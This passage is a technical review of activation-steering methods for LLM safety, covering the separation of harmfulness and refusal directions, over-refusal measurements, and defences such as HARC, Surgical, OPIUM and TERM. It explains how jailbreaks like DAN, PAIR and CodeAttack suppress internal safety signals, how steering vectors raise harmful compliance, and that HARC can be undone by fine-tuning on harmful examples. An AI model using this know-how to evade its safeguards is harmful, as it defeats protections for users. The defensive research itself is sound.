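Zhang and colleagues argue that because v_a and v_b are at right angles, a prompt's projection on v_a carries no information about whether it is benign. This doesn't follow. Whether two projections are related also depends on how the prompts are spread out. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, which records how their coordinates vary together, then

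covariance of the two projections = v_aᵀΣv_b

When v_a and v_b are at right angles, v_aᵀv_b is zero, but v_aᵀΣv_b can still be large. v_aᵀΣv_b is guaranteed to be zero only in special cases, such as when the outputs vary equally in every direction.

Take 100 prompts for a model that makes few mistakes:

| Prompts | Number | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, answered | 45 | 1 | 1 |
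| Harmless, refused | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful, refused | 45 | −1 | −1 |

An SVM trained on these prompts gives v_a = (1, 0) and v_b = (0, 1), which are at right angles. But 45 of the 50 prompts with a positive answer score are harmless, so the answer score predicts harmlessness with 90% accuracy. The correlation between the two scores is 0.8.

The angle also depends on the fitting method. For the same 100 prompts, the difference in means gives (1.6, 2) for harmlessness and (2, 1.6) for answering, which are 13 degrees apart. The means depend on how many prompts lie at each point, while the SVM directions here do not. Two papers could therefore report angles of 90 and 13 degrees for the same data.

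If each of the four groups had 25 prompts, the correlation would be zero and the argument would hold. Choosing prompts that models get wrong makes the groups closer to equal in size, so the scores may look more independent in these experiments than they would on ordinary prompts.

In real models, too, two directions can be far apart and still carry much of the same information. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares two directions for harmful intent in four small chat models, one from the last token and one from the maximum values across the prompt's tokens. They were about 73 degrees apart on average. Even when applied to the activations normally used for the other, each direction ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% to nearly 100% of the time.

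The angle between v_a and v_b is also hard to interpret because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues reply that v_a and v_b classify prompts well and so can't be random. That accuracy is good evidence that the vectors are meaningful, but classifiers fitted to a few hundred prompts also pick up chance features of those prompts, which pushes the measured angle toward 90 degrees.

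LLM-VA could still work. The weight change can help only if the benign score predicts harm better than the answer score it replaces, and that can be true at any angle between the two vectors.

### Testing the separation by changing the hidden state

An angle between two fitted vectors is weak evidence that a model treats harmfulness and refusal separately. A better test is to push the model's hidden states along each vector and see whether the effects differ. Researchers at Northeastern University and Stanford report such a test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

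They first noticed that models refused fewer harmful requests when the usual markers after the user's text were missing. This suggested that refusal often forms at those markers, after the model has processed the request. They then compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last marker to see which prompts lay close together at each position.

At the last token of the request, prompts grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the last marker, prompts grouped by whether the model would refuse, so the refused harmless requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones.

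The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. But steering a model along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, so one couldn't distinguish the directions by refusal rates alone.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, the usual answer is "No". Pushing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the usual answer is "Certainly", and pushing against the harmfulness direction changed it to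 "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than cause refusals. If it only promoted refusal words, it would not have produced "Certainly". But the test is less informative about the refusal direction, because "No" is also a word models use to refuse. A push along the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb request, where it is the wrong answer. The model may have kept its assessment of the cake request, or the push may have promoted the word "No" regardless of that assessment.

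When the researchers discussed their results online, a reader raised the related objection that saying "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may act shallowly by producing refusal words. They also said that a steered model sometimes ignored the question and declined to answer when it wasn't instructed to choose between two words.

Another kind of evidence comes from abliterated models, which are open models whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* finds that a probe detects harmful requests about equally well in these models and in the chat models they came from. The probe also works on base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training. The signal it detects must therefore be at least partly separate from refusal.

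Every AdvBench instruction in the study originally ended with a full stop and almost none of the ordinary instructions did, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by checking only the final character. The study removed final punctuation before probing, so the probes could not rely on this difference. Other differences in style may remain, and the prompts included no disguised requests.

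### The layer and the type of jailbreak

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the separation between harmfulness and refusal depends on the layer. They computed each direction as a difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and much closer to a right angle between layers 20 and 28. Zhang and colleagues had found angles near 90 degrees throughout the same model, but they used SVMs and read each block's output instead of the residual stream. Either choice could explain the different results.

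Chua and colleagues also looked at successful jailbreaks in layer 27 and found that different attacks hide different signals:

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAN | Asks the model to play a character | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

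LLM-VA should work well on attacks like DAN, where the benign vector can still detect the harm. It could make PAIR attacks more likely to succeed, because it would replace a useful refusal signal with a misleading benign one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that an attacker who can manipulate the safety reading could get past the defence.

The harmfulness signal often returns once the model starts to reply. At the point in the reply where each attack's signals were strongest, DAN and PAIR attacks looked much like plain harmful requests, and CodeAttack at least differed from harmless prompts. By then the model had already begun to comply. LLM-VA's new weights also process the reply's tokens, so they might respond to this later signal, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they do.

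Chua and colleagues used the finding to design HARC, a fine-tuning method that trains the model to show both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, in both the prompt and the reply. The training also teaches the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The table compares HARC with CAST and with ordinary refusal training on the same data. CoCoNot's harmless prompts are a second test of over-refusal.

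| Model | Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safe XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
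| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC greatly reduced jailbreaks and also lowered over-refusal on three of the four measures. Average scores on five tests of general ability were as good as before. Refusal training on the same data stopped many jailbreaks but at least doubled over-refusal, so the data alone can't explain HARC's results. The term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's may account for some of the improvement, since ordinary refusal training lacked it.

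HARC helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the training strengthens existing signals, and CodeAttack prompts produce hardly any. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the defence by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Over-refusals lie among answered prompts

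Separating harmfulness from refusal doesn't show whether a model refuses harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied this by asking Llama-3.1-8B to translate a text, judge its sentiment, decode it, answer a question from it or rephrase it. The same kinds of text were used across these tasks, from everyday instructions to openly harmful requests.

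They count any refusal to perform a harmless task as over-refusal, even when the text involved is dangerous. One of their examples is refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home. Some people would defend that refusal, so the results may not fully carry over to cases like refusing the request about killing the lights.

Maskey and colleagues computed one direction for each kind of refusal, both starting from the harmless prompts that the model answered:

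harmful refusal direction = (mean of refused harmful prompts) − (mean of answered harmless prompts)

over-refusal direction = (mean of refused harmless prompts) − (mean of answered harmless prompts)

At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the harmful refusal direction and the over-refusal direction was 0.41. The harmful refusal direction was much the same for every task, but the over-refusal direction was shorter and varied by task. In the middle layers, prompts grouped mainly by task. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separated ones, separation between tasks peaked at 0.45, while separation between refused and answered prompts within a task never exceeded 0.17. An over-refused translation request therefore lay close to the translation requests the model answered, not in a separate region with the refused harmful prompts.

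Maskey and colleagues' result seems to conflict with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which reports that over-refused prompts lie near refused harmful ones at the last marker. Maskey and colleagues also read the final token. Both results can be right if tasks differ from each other much more than answering differs from refusing. Two translation requests would then lie close together even if the model refused only one of them, and the small difference between them could still point partly toward refusal.

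*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention (2025)* reports that, in three models, over-refused prompts resemble malicious prompts more than normal prompts do. This is compatible with both results, because a prompt can be closer to the harmful region than the average harmless prompt is and still be closest to answered prompts of the same type.

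The original evidence for task dependence is thin. All 48 over-refusals came from only two tasks, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues later extended the study to 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts, with 233 over-refusals, though 155 of those came from a single task, picking out keywords. They also repeated it on two other models and measured how much of the variation in each set of directions one shared direction could capture:

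| Model | Harmful refusals captured | Over-refusals captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

One direction captures most of the variation in harmful refusals on all three models. Over-refusals are clearly more varied only on Llama. On Gemma-3, the harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. On Llama, the similarity was originally 0.41 but rose to 0.67 in the larger study. Maskey and colleagues describe the over-refusal result as established on Llama and weaker on the other models.

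Joad and colleagues also found that the effect of removing the direction for over-refusal on XSTest differed greatly between models. Qwen-7B stopped refusing 73.5% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, compared with 32.9% for Llama-3-8B and 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen-7B, then, most correct refusals also depended on a direction computed from mistaken ones.

### What this means for reversing a single vector

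SCANS adds a vector to cause refusals and subtracts the same vector to prevent them. AdaSteer's compliance vector is also a multiple of its rejection direction. If over-refusals have their own directions, subtracting the vector for harmful refusals corrects them only indirectly.

With a cosine similarity of 0.41, a push of length 1 against the harmful refusal direction moves the hidden state 0.41 back along the over-refusal direction and 0.91 sideways. Undoing an over-refusal shift of length 1 would therefore take a push of about 2.4, which would also move the state about 2.2 sideways. At Gemma-3's similarity of 0.90, the push would be about 1.1 and the sideways movement about 0.5. Sideways movement could be one reason strong steering damages ordinary answers, though nobody has tested this directly.

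Maskey and colleagues tested the idea on Llama by removing the harmful refusal direction from every prompt's hidden states. They compared this with an earlier method of their own that steers differently for each task:

| Type of refusal | Before | Shared direction removed | Task-specific steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 65% | 20% | 30% |

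Removing the shared direction reduced over-refusal by 30 points and correct refusal by 45. Task-specific steering eliminated all the over-refusals in the test but still reduced correct refusal by 35 points, so it is hardly safe to use on every prompt. It also requires identifying the user's task, which is easy when the prompt begins with "Translate" but much harder in open conversation.

The 45-point loss is weak evidence about SCANS, because Maskey and colleagues intervened on every prompt, whereas SCANS subtracts its vector only from prompts that its classifier labels harmless. The 25% over-refusal that remained is more relevant. Removing a direction sets its score to zero, while SCANS subtracts several times the vector's length and can push the score far below zero. That may be enough to overcome the remaining over-refusals too. SCANS removed nearly all of Llama-2-7B's refusals on OKTest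 this way, so subtracting a vector can work even if its direction is imperfect, though the model's MMLU score also fell.

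## Methods that pursue both goals without sorting prompts first

SCANS and AdaSteer use the prompt's hidden states to determine how to steer the model, so they push it toward compliance when they misclassify a harmful prompt as harmless. A developer could avoid these errors by making the same change for every prompt. The simplest such change, a constant push toward compliance, reduces over-refusal, but it also pushes the model to comply with every harmful prompt, while SCANS does this only for the ones it misclassifies.

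### A compliance push for every prompt

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured the drawbacks of this. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusing reply and a short complying one, and found the direction that separates the two kinds of reply in hidden-state space. They then shifted the hidden states of three models along this direction, toward compliance. They tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench, first in plain form and then with an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies.

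| Model | Harmless instructions refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 9% → 6% | 0% → 16.0% | 77.0% → 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% → 0% | 2.0% → 38.5% | 71.0% → 81.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% → 1% | 3.3% → 25.5% | 71.0% → 93.5% |

On Llama-3-8B, the push removed two refusals in 100 harmless instructions, but it also raised the number of plain harmful requests the model answered from 8 to 154 out of 400.

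A vector can weaken refusals even if it is unrelated to refusal. When Xiong and colleagues pushed the same models toward replying in JSON, a data format, the share of plain harmful requests answered rose to between 11.5% and 20%. The compliance vector had a smaller effect on plain requests on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, where the share answered rose from 0% to 6% (of 50 requests). Under attack, the share rose from 62% to 84%, about as much as on Gemma-7B.

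They base their explanation on an earlier hypothesis that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model tends to keep refusing if it begins with an apology, and to keep answering if it begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket. When they compared the word probabilities of the steered and unsteered models, the difference was largest in the first few tokens. Steering also moved the hidden states of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot for one late layer, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed the boundary, but such plots distort distances, so the exact share means little.

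In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. Jailbreak success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on one type of jailbreak in the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, but almost none in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced its effect on jailbreaks.

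A developer can also include harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues built one from 50 harmless prompts with complying replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusing replies. With this mixed vector, Llama-3-8B answered 5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 36% under the ordinary compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively. The mixed vector did little damage, but it also helped little, reducing refusals of harmless instructions only from 2% to 1%. Llama-3-8B rarely refuses everyday instructions, so it remains unclear whether the vector would help with prompts like those in OR-Bench.

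### Removing what false refusals do not share with true ones

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, had already tried to remove only the signal behind mistaken refusals. They compute the usual refusal vector r from harmful and ordinary harmless prompts, and a second vector w from harmless prompts that look harmful:

w = (mean of h over harmless prompts that look harmful) − (mean of h over ordinary harmless prompts)

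The harmless prompts that look harmful come from the hard OR-Bench subset, and the method keeps only those that the model leans toward refusing. Ablating a vector means removing the part of every hidden state that lies along it. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, then

h' = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Ablating w itself turned out to be unsafe, because w and r overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore first remove the shared part. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, they compute

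w' = w − λ(r̂·w)r̂

and ablate w' instead. With λ = 1, w' is at right angles to r.

Suppose the mean is (0, 0) for ordinary harmless prompts, (5, 0) for harmful prompts and (3, 4) for prompts like "kill the lights", and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 4. Then r̂ is (1, 0), w is (3, 4) and w' is (0, 4).

| Vector ablated | Harmful request | "Kill the lights" |
| --- | --- | --- |
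| None | (5, 0), refuses | (3, 4), refuses |
| w | (3.2, −2.4), answers | (0, 0), answers |
| w' | (5, 0), refuses | (3, 0), answers |

Llama-2-7B behaved much like this:

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| r | 93.0% | 100% |
| w | 46.1% | 100% |
| w' | 3.1% | 65.6% |

In the formula for h', the size of the change is ŵ·h, a projection of the prompt's own hidden state. The method therefore still takes a linear reading of every prompt, and this reading replaces the classifier. There is no threshold, and the method subtracts a lot from prompts with a large reading and almost nothing from prompts with a small one. The developer uses the labels only to compute the vectors. Because the reading and the subtraction are both linear, the developer can build them into the model's weights in advance, as with LLM-VA,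 and the model then runs at its normal speed.

λ sets how cautious the model remains. At λ = 1, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it answered with warnings, and at 0.6 it gave plain instructions. Lower values also made the models answer harmful requests more often, and Wang and colleagues advise keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for three of the four models in this test.

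These results are two years old, and most of the models are older. Across five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, while MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The gains on OKTest were much smaller, at most six points, and two models got slightly worse. A vector computed from OR-Bench seems to correct mainly OR-Bench's kind of over-refusal, which fits the finding by Maskey and colleagues that over-refusals vary by task. The choice of ordinary harmless prompts may matter too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites an experiment in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction. A vector computed from prompts that aren't matched by topic could therefore depend partly on topic.

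Wang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B refused 14.8% of safe XSTest prompts with the method and 8.2% with SCANS, slightly below the 9.2% that Cao and colleagues gave for SCANS. But the model also refused every unsafe prompt with the method, whereas with SCANS it failed to refuse 6.5%. The method barely changed the model's MMLU score, while SCANS lowered it by nearly seven points.

Wang and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and ablating a false-refusal vector adds nothing that would make a model refuse a jailbreak. They also tried adding the refusal vector r, which made the model refuse more, but they advised against it because it lowered scores on general tests. Later papers nevertheless use a method called Surgical, named after Wang and colleagues' paper, as a jailbreak defence, and it stopped most of the attacks on Gemma-2-9B in the AdaSteer experiments.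 Ablating the false-refusal vector w' alone could hardly have done that, so those experiments probably added a refusal vector too. If so, Surgical's poor over-refusal results on some newer models are weak evidence about the original method.

### OPIUM, which optimises a single vector

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a July workshop, also adds one vector to every prompt's hidden state, but finds it by gradient descent. The method starts from an ordinary refusal vector v_R, which stops some harmful requests but causes over-refusal. It then looks for a vector v that has the same effect as v_R on harmful prompts and no effect on harmless ones.

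Let z(x, v) be the last token's hidden state for prompt x, measured a few layers after the model receives the push v. OPIUM minimises

L(v) = ‖z(harmful, v) − z(harmful, v_R)‖² + λ‖z(harmless, v) − z(harmless, 0)‖²

The first term keeps harmful prompts where the refusal vector would put them. The second, weighted by λ = 0.5, keeps harmless prompts where they would be with no push. The model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. After each step, OPIUM rescales v to the length of v_R, so v can't satisfy the second term just by shrinking. For the over-refusal experiment, Aravindan and colleagues used 80 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones from FalseReject.

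It is not obvious that a fixed vector can do this. If the layers between the push and the measurement were linear, v would shift z by the same amount u for every prompt, and v_R would shift it by u_R. The loss would then be

‖u − u_R‖² + 0.5‖u‖²

which is smallest at u = u_R/1.5. OPIUM would have found a refusal vector with two-thirds of the original effect on harmful and harmless prompts alike, and would have kept its length by pointing partly in directions that the later layers ignore. Real layers are not linear, so the same push can have different effects on different prompts. Those layers do the work of the classifier. OPIUM uses labelled prompts to search for a push that they will pass on for harmful requests and cancel for harmless ones.

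The results below cover 318 FalseReject prompts and 320 HarmBench requests that the optimisation did not use. Partial answers count as neither refusals nor full answers.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully answered | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 4.7% | 32.5% |
| With refusal vector | 38.4% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| With OPIUM | 61.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
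| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 43.4% | 25.3% |
| With refusal vector | 39.0% | 48.1% | 15.3% |
| With OPIUM | 41.0% | 45.9% | 20.3% |

On Llama, OPIUM scores almost exactly halfway between the unsteered model and the refusal vector on all three measures. A refusal vector at about half strength might have scored the same. Aravindan and colleagues do not report results for a weaker refusal vector, so the Llama results are poor evidence that OPIUM separates the two kinds of prompt.

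OPIUM did better on Qwen, where it kept about a quarter of the refusal vector's safety gain but caused only about a seventh of its extra refusals. Qwen also fully answered more harmless prompts than it did without steering. However, both Qwen and Llama refused slightly more harmless prompts outright with OPIUM than without it. This would be expected from the second objective, whose target for a harmless prompt is the unsteered hidden state, as in AlphaSteer. This form of OPIUM can limit the over-refusal that a defence adds, but it has no term for removing over-refusal the model already had.

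All the harmful requests were plain ones, so the experiment gives no evidence about jailbreaks.

Aravindan and colleagues also used OPIUM to repair vectors of the kind that worried Xiong and colleagues. The objectives swap roles here, so the vector should keep its useful effect on harmless prompts, while the model should respond to harmful prompts as if unsteered. One vector, meant to make Qwen2.5-7B more willing to accept correction or shutdown, raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM lowered this to 26.6% when it compared hidden states at layer 24, but only to 34.1% when it compared the model's final outputs. The best place to compare also differed between models, and there is no known rule for choosing it in advance.

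### TERM, which rescales a layer's own update

The methods described so far all need a direction for refusal or compliance, but the defence in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention and, depending on the result, shrinks or reverses the update that one layer is about to add to the hidden state.

An attention head assigns each earlier token a weight p, and the weights add up to 1. Over K tokens, the normalised entropy of the weights is

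H = −(sum of p·log p) / log K

This is 0 if the head attends to a single token and 1 if it attends to all K equally. If it splits its attention evenly between two tokens out of four, H is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. TERM averages H over all the heads in one layer and over the most recent tokens. For each new token of the reply, it then works as follows:

1. Subtract the average entropy at the end of the prompt, and a small margin, from the current entropy. Call the difference d.
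2. Divide d by its recent typical size, which comes from a running average of d² that gives the newest value a weight of 0.08. Call the result s.
3. Turn s into an activation between 0 and 1 with a steep S-shaped function, which is 0.5 at s = 0.3.
4. Set the control signal C to half its previous value plus half the new activation.
5. Compute ω = 1 − 9C, and replace any value below −1 with −1.
6. Replace the layer's output with (layer input) + ω·R, where R is the update that the layer would normally add.

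At ω = 1 the layer works normally, at 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts what it would have added. The numbers are the reference settings for Llama-3.1-8B, where TERM reads and changes layer 12.

With these settings, TERM mostly turns on or off rather than varying with the size of d. At the first step, the running average contains only 0.08·d². Dividing d by the square root of that average gives an s of 3.5 if d is positive and −3.5 if it is negative, whatever the size of d, unless d is so small that a built-in floor takes over. A positive d gives an activation of almost 1, so C is 0.5 and ω is −1, while a negative d gives an activation of almost 0 and leaves the layer alone. A single activation disturbs the layer for several tokens. If a positive first step is followed only by negative ones, C falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, while ω stays at −1 for one more step and then rises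 to −0.1 and 0.4.

### What tells harmful and harmless prompts apart in TERM

TERM changes the layer's output by (ω − 1)R. If r is a refusal direction of length 1, the hidden state's score along it changes by

(ω − 1)(r·R)

At full reversal, TERM changes the score by −2(r·R) relative to the unmodified layer. If the layer would have lowered the score by 3, TERM raises it by 3, a difference of 6, and an increase of 2 would likewise become a decrease of 2. The same operation can therefore push one prompt toward refusal and another away from it, depending on whether the layer would have raised or lowered the score.

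Dang and colleagues added a refusal direction to their Llama-3.1-8B plots after the fact. The average hidden state turned toward refusal for harmful prompts disguised by the GCG attack and away from it for safe XSTest prompts, which is the goal of two-way steering. Both shifts were still visible in the final layer. However, Dang and colleagues measured the angles in a two-dimensional projection, and these may not match the angles in the full space.

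Another of their experiments suggests that the control signal is more often low on jailbreaks than high. They recorded the signal on 3,600 jailbreak and harmless prompts without changing the models' replies. Treating high values as a sign of attack caught almost no jailbreaks. A version that used the data to decide whether high or low values indicated an attack caught 77% within 32 tokens, with false alarms on 4.4% of the harmless prompts. If the same pattern holds while TERM is running, TERM does not protect the model by intervening harder on attacks. The separation would have to come mostly from R, meaning from how the model itself processes the two kinds of prompt.

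Labelled prompts also help to choose the layer at which to intervene. Dang and colleagues found many layers where attention entropy almost perfectly separates the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When general harmless instructions replaced the mathematics problems, the separation at many of these layers was no better than chance. The choice of layer matters because intervening at layer 32 instead of layer 12 made Llama refuse more than 96% of safe XSTest prompts.

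### TERM's results and its baselines

The table shows average defence success against the seven attacks from the AdaSteer experiments, and the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest. The third column of figures excludes Cipher, the attack that encodes requests.

| Model | Method | Defence success | Benign refusals | Defence success without Cipher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
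| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.1% | 5.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surgical | 75.7% | 17.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaSteer | 91.9% | 2.1% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.4% | 5.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Surgical | 40.0% | 4.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaSteer | 91.7% | 8.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TERM | 98.4% | 0.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 30.3% | 13.7% | 35.3% |
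| Gemma-2-9B | Surgical | 79.0% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdaSteer | 85.9% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TERM | 89.3% | 6.8% | 87.5% |

TERM has the best averages on all three models, but the comparison is probably unfair. The averages for the other methods match those Zhao and colleagues published with AdaSteer, so Dang and colleagues seem to have copied them. Under Zhao and colleagues' strict scoring, all three unsteered models scored zero on Cipher. Dang and colleagues tested nine other models, which scored between 91% and 99% on Cipher without steering. Two weakened versions of TERM that stopped few other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B also scored 99% on it. The two groups must have scored Cipher replies differently or used different prompts.

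Without the Cipher attack, TERM's lead over AdaSteer shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.2 on Llama and disappears on Gemma, where Surgical comes first. Different scoring may have affected the results on the other attacks too.

A separate comparison of TERM with AlphaSteer covers six of the attacks. AlphaSteer stopped more of them on Gemma (99.3% against 89.2% for TERM) and about the same share on Qwen, while TERM stopped more on Llama. All three models refused fewer safe XSTest prompts with TERM, most clearly Gemma (5.2% against 20.8% with AlphaSteer).

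The low over-refusal figures may also somewhat understate how often TERM refuses safe prompts. Dang and colleagues tried many values for TERM's settings on Llama, and the reference values gave the lowest refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, 1.2%, the same rate as in the main results. Varying the strength and memory of the control signal gave rates of up to 6%. They published no results on a harder set such as OR-Bench or FalseReject.

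Removing parts of the algorithm had large effects on Llama:

| Version | Defence success | Benign refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| No comparison with the prompt's entropy | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 94.0% | 83.4% |
| No division by typical size | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| Update can shrink but not reverse | 41.7% | 3.3% |

The last row shows that TERM depends on reversing the layer's update, since shrinking the update without reversing it stopped few attacks. The second row is hard to reconcile with another test, in which varying the length of prompt used for the entropy comparison from 2 to 256 tokens changed neither score. If the comparison is so important, the prompt length should make at least a small difference.

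### Gains and losses on newer models

The tests on the nine other models are more useful, because Dang and colleagues ran each model with and without TERM under the same conditions. With TERM, defence success rose on all nine, while over-refusal fell on five and rose on four.

| Model | Defence success | Benign refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6% → 87.0% | 12.6% → 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
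| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6% → 95.6% | 7.8% → 7.7% |

Except on Qwen3-1.7B, these gains are far smaller than those on the three main models. Qwen3.5-9B already resisted nearly all the attacks, so TERM could improve its resistance only slightly.

The averages also combine improvements and regressions. With TERM, Qwen3-14B newly blocked 15.9% of all attack prompts but let through another 8.6% that it had previously blocked. It stopped refusing 1.6% of the harmless prompts and started refusing another 6.0%. All five Qwen3 models in this analysis had some newly successful attacks and some new refusals of harmless prompts. A method with no classifier can therefore still make a classifier's two mistakes, by weakening a correct refusal or causing a false one.

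With TERM, Llama-3.1-8B kept 94.3% of its normal speed. Judges rated the steered models' everyday answers about equal to the original models' answers, with win rates between 48.8% and 51.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed on Gemma-2-9B, and MMLU scores moved by less than a point. Dang and colleagues leave to future work attacks that adapt to the defence and attacks spread over several turns of conversation.
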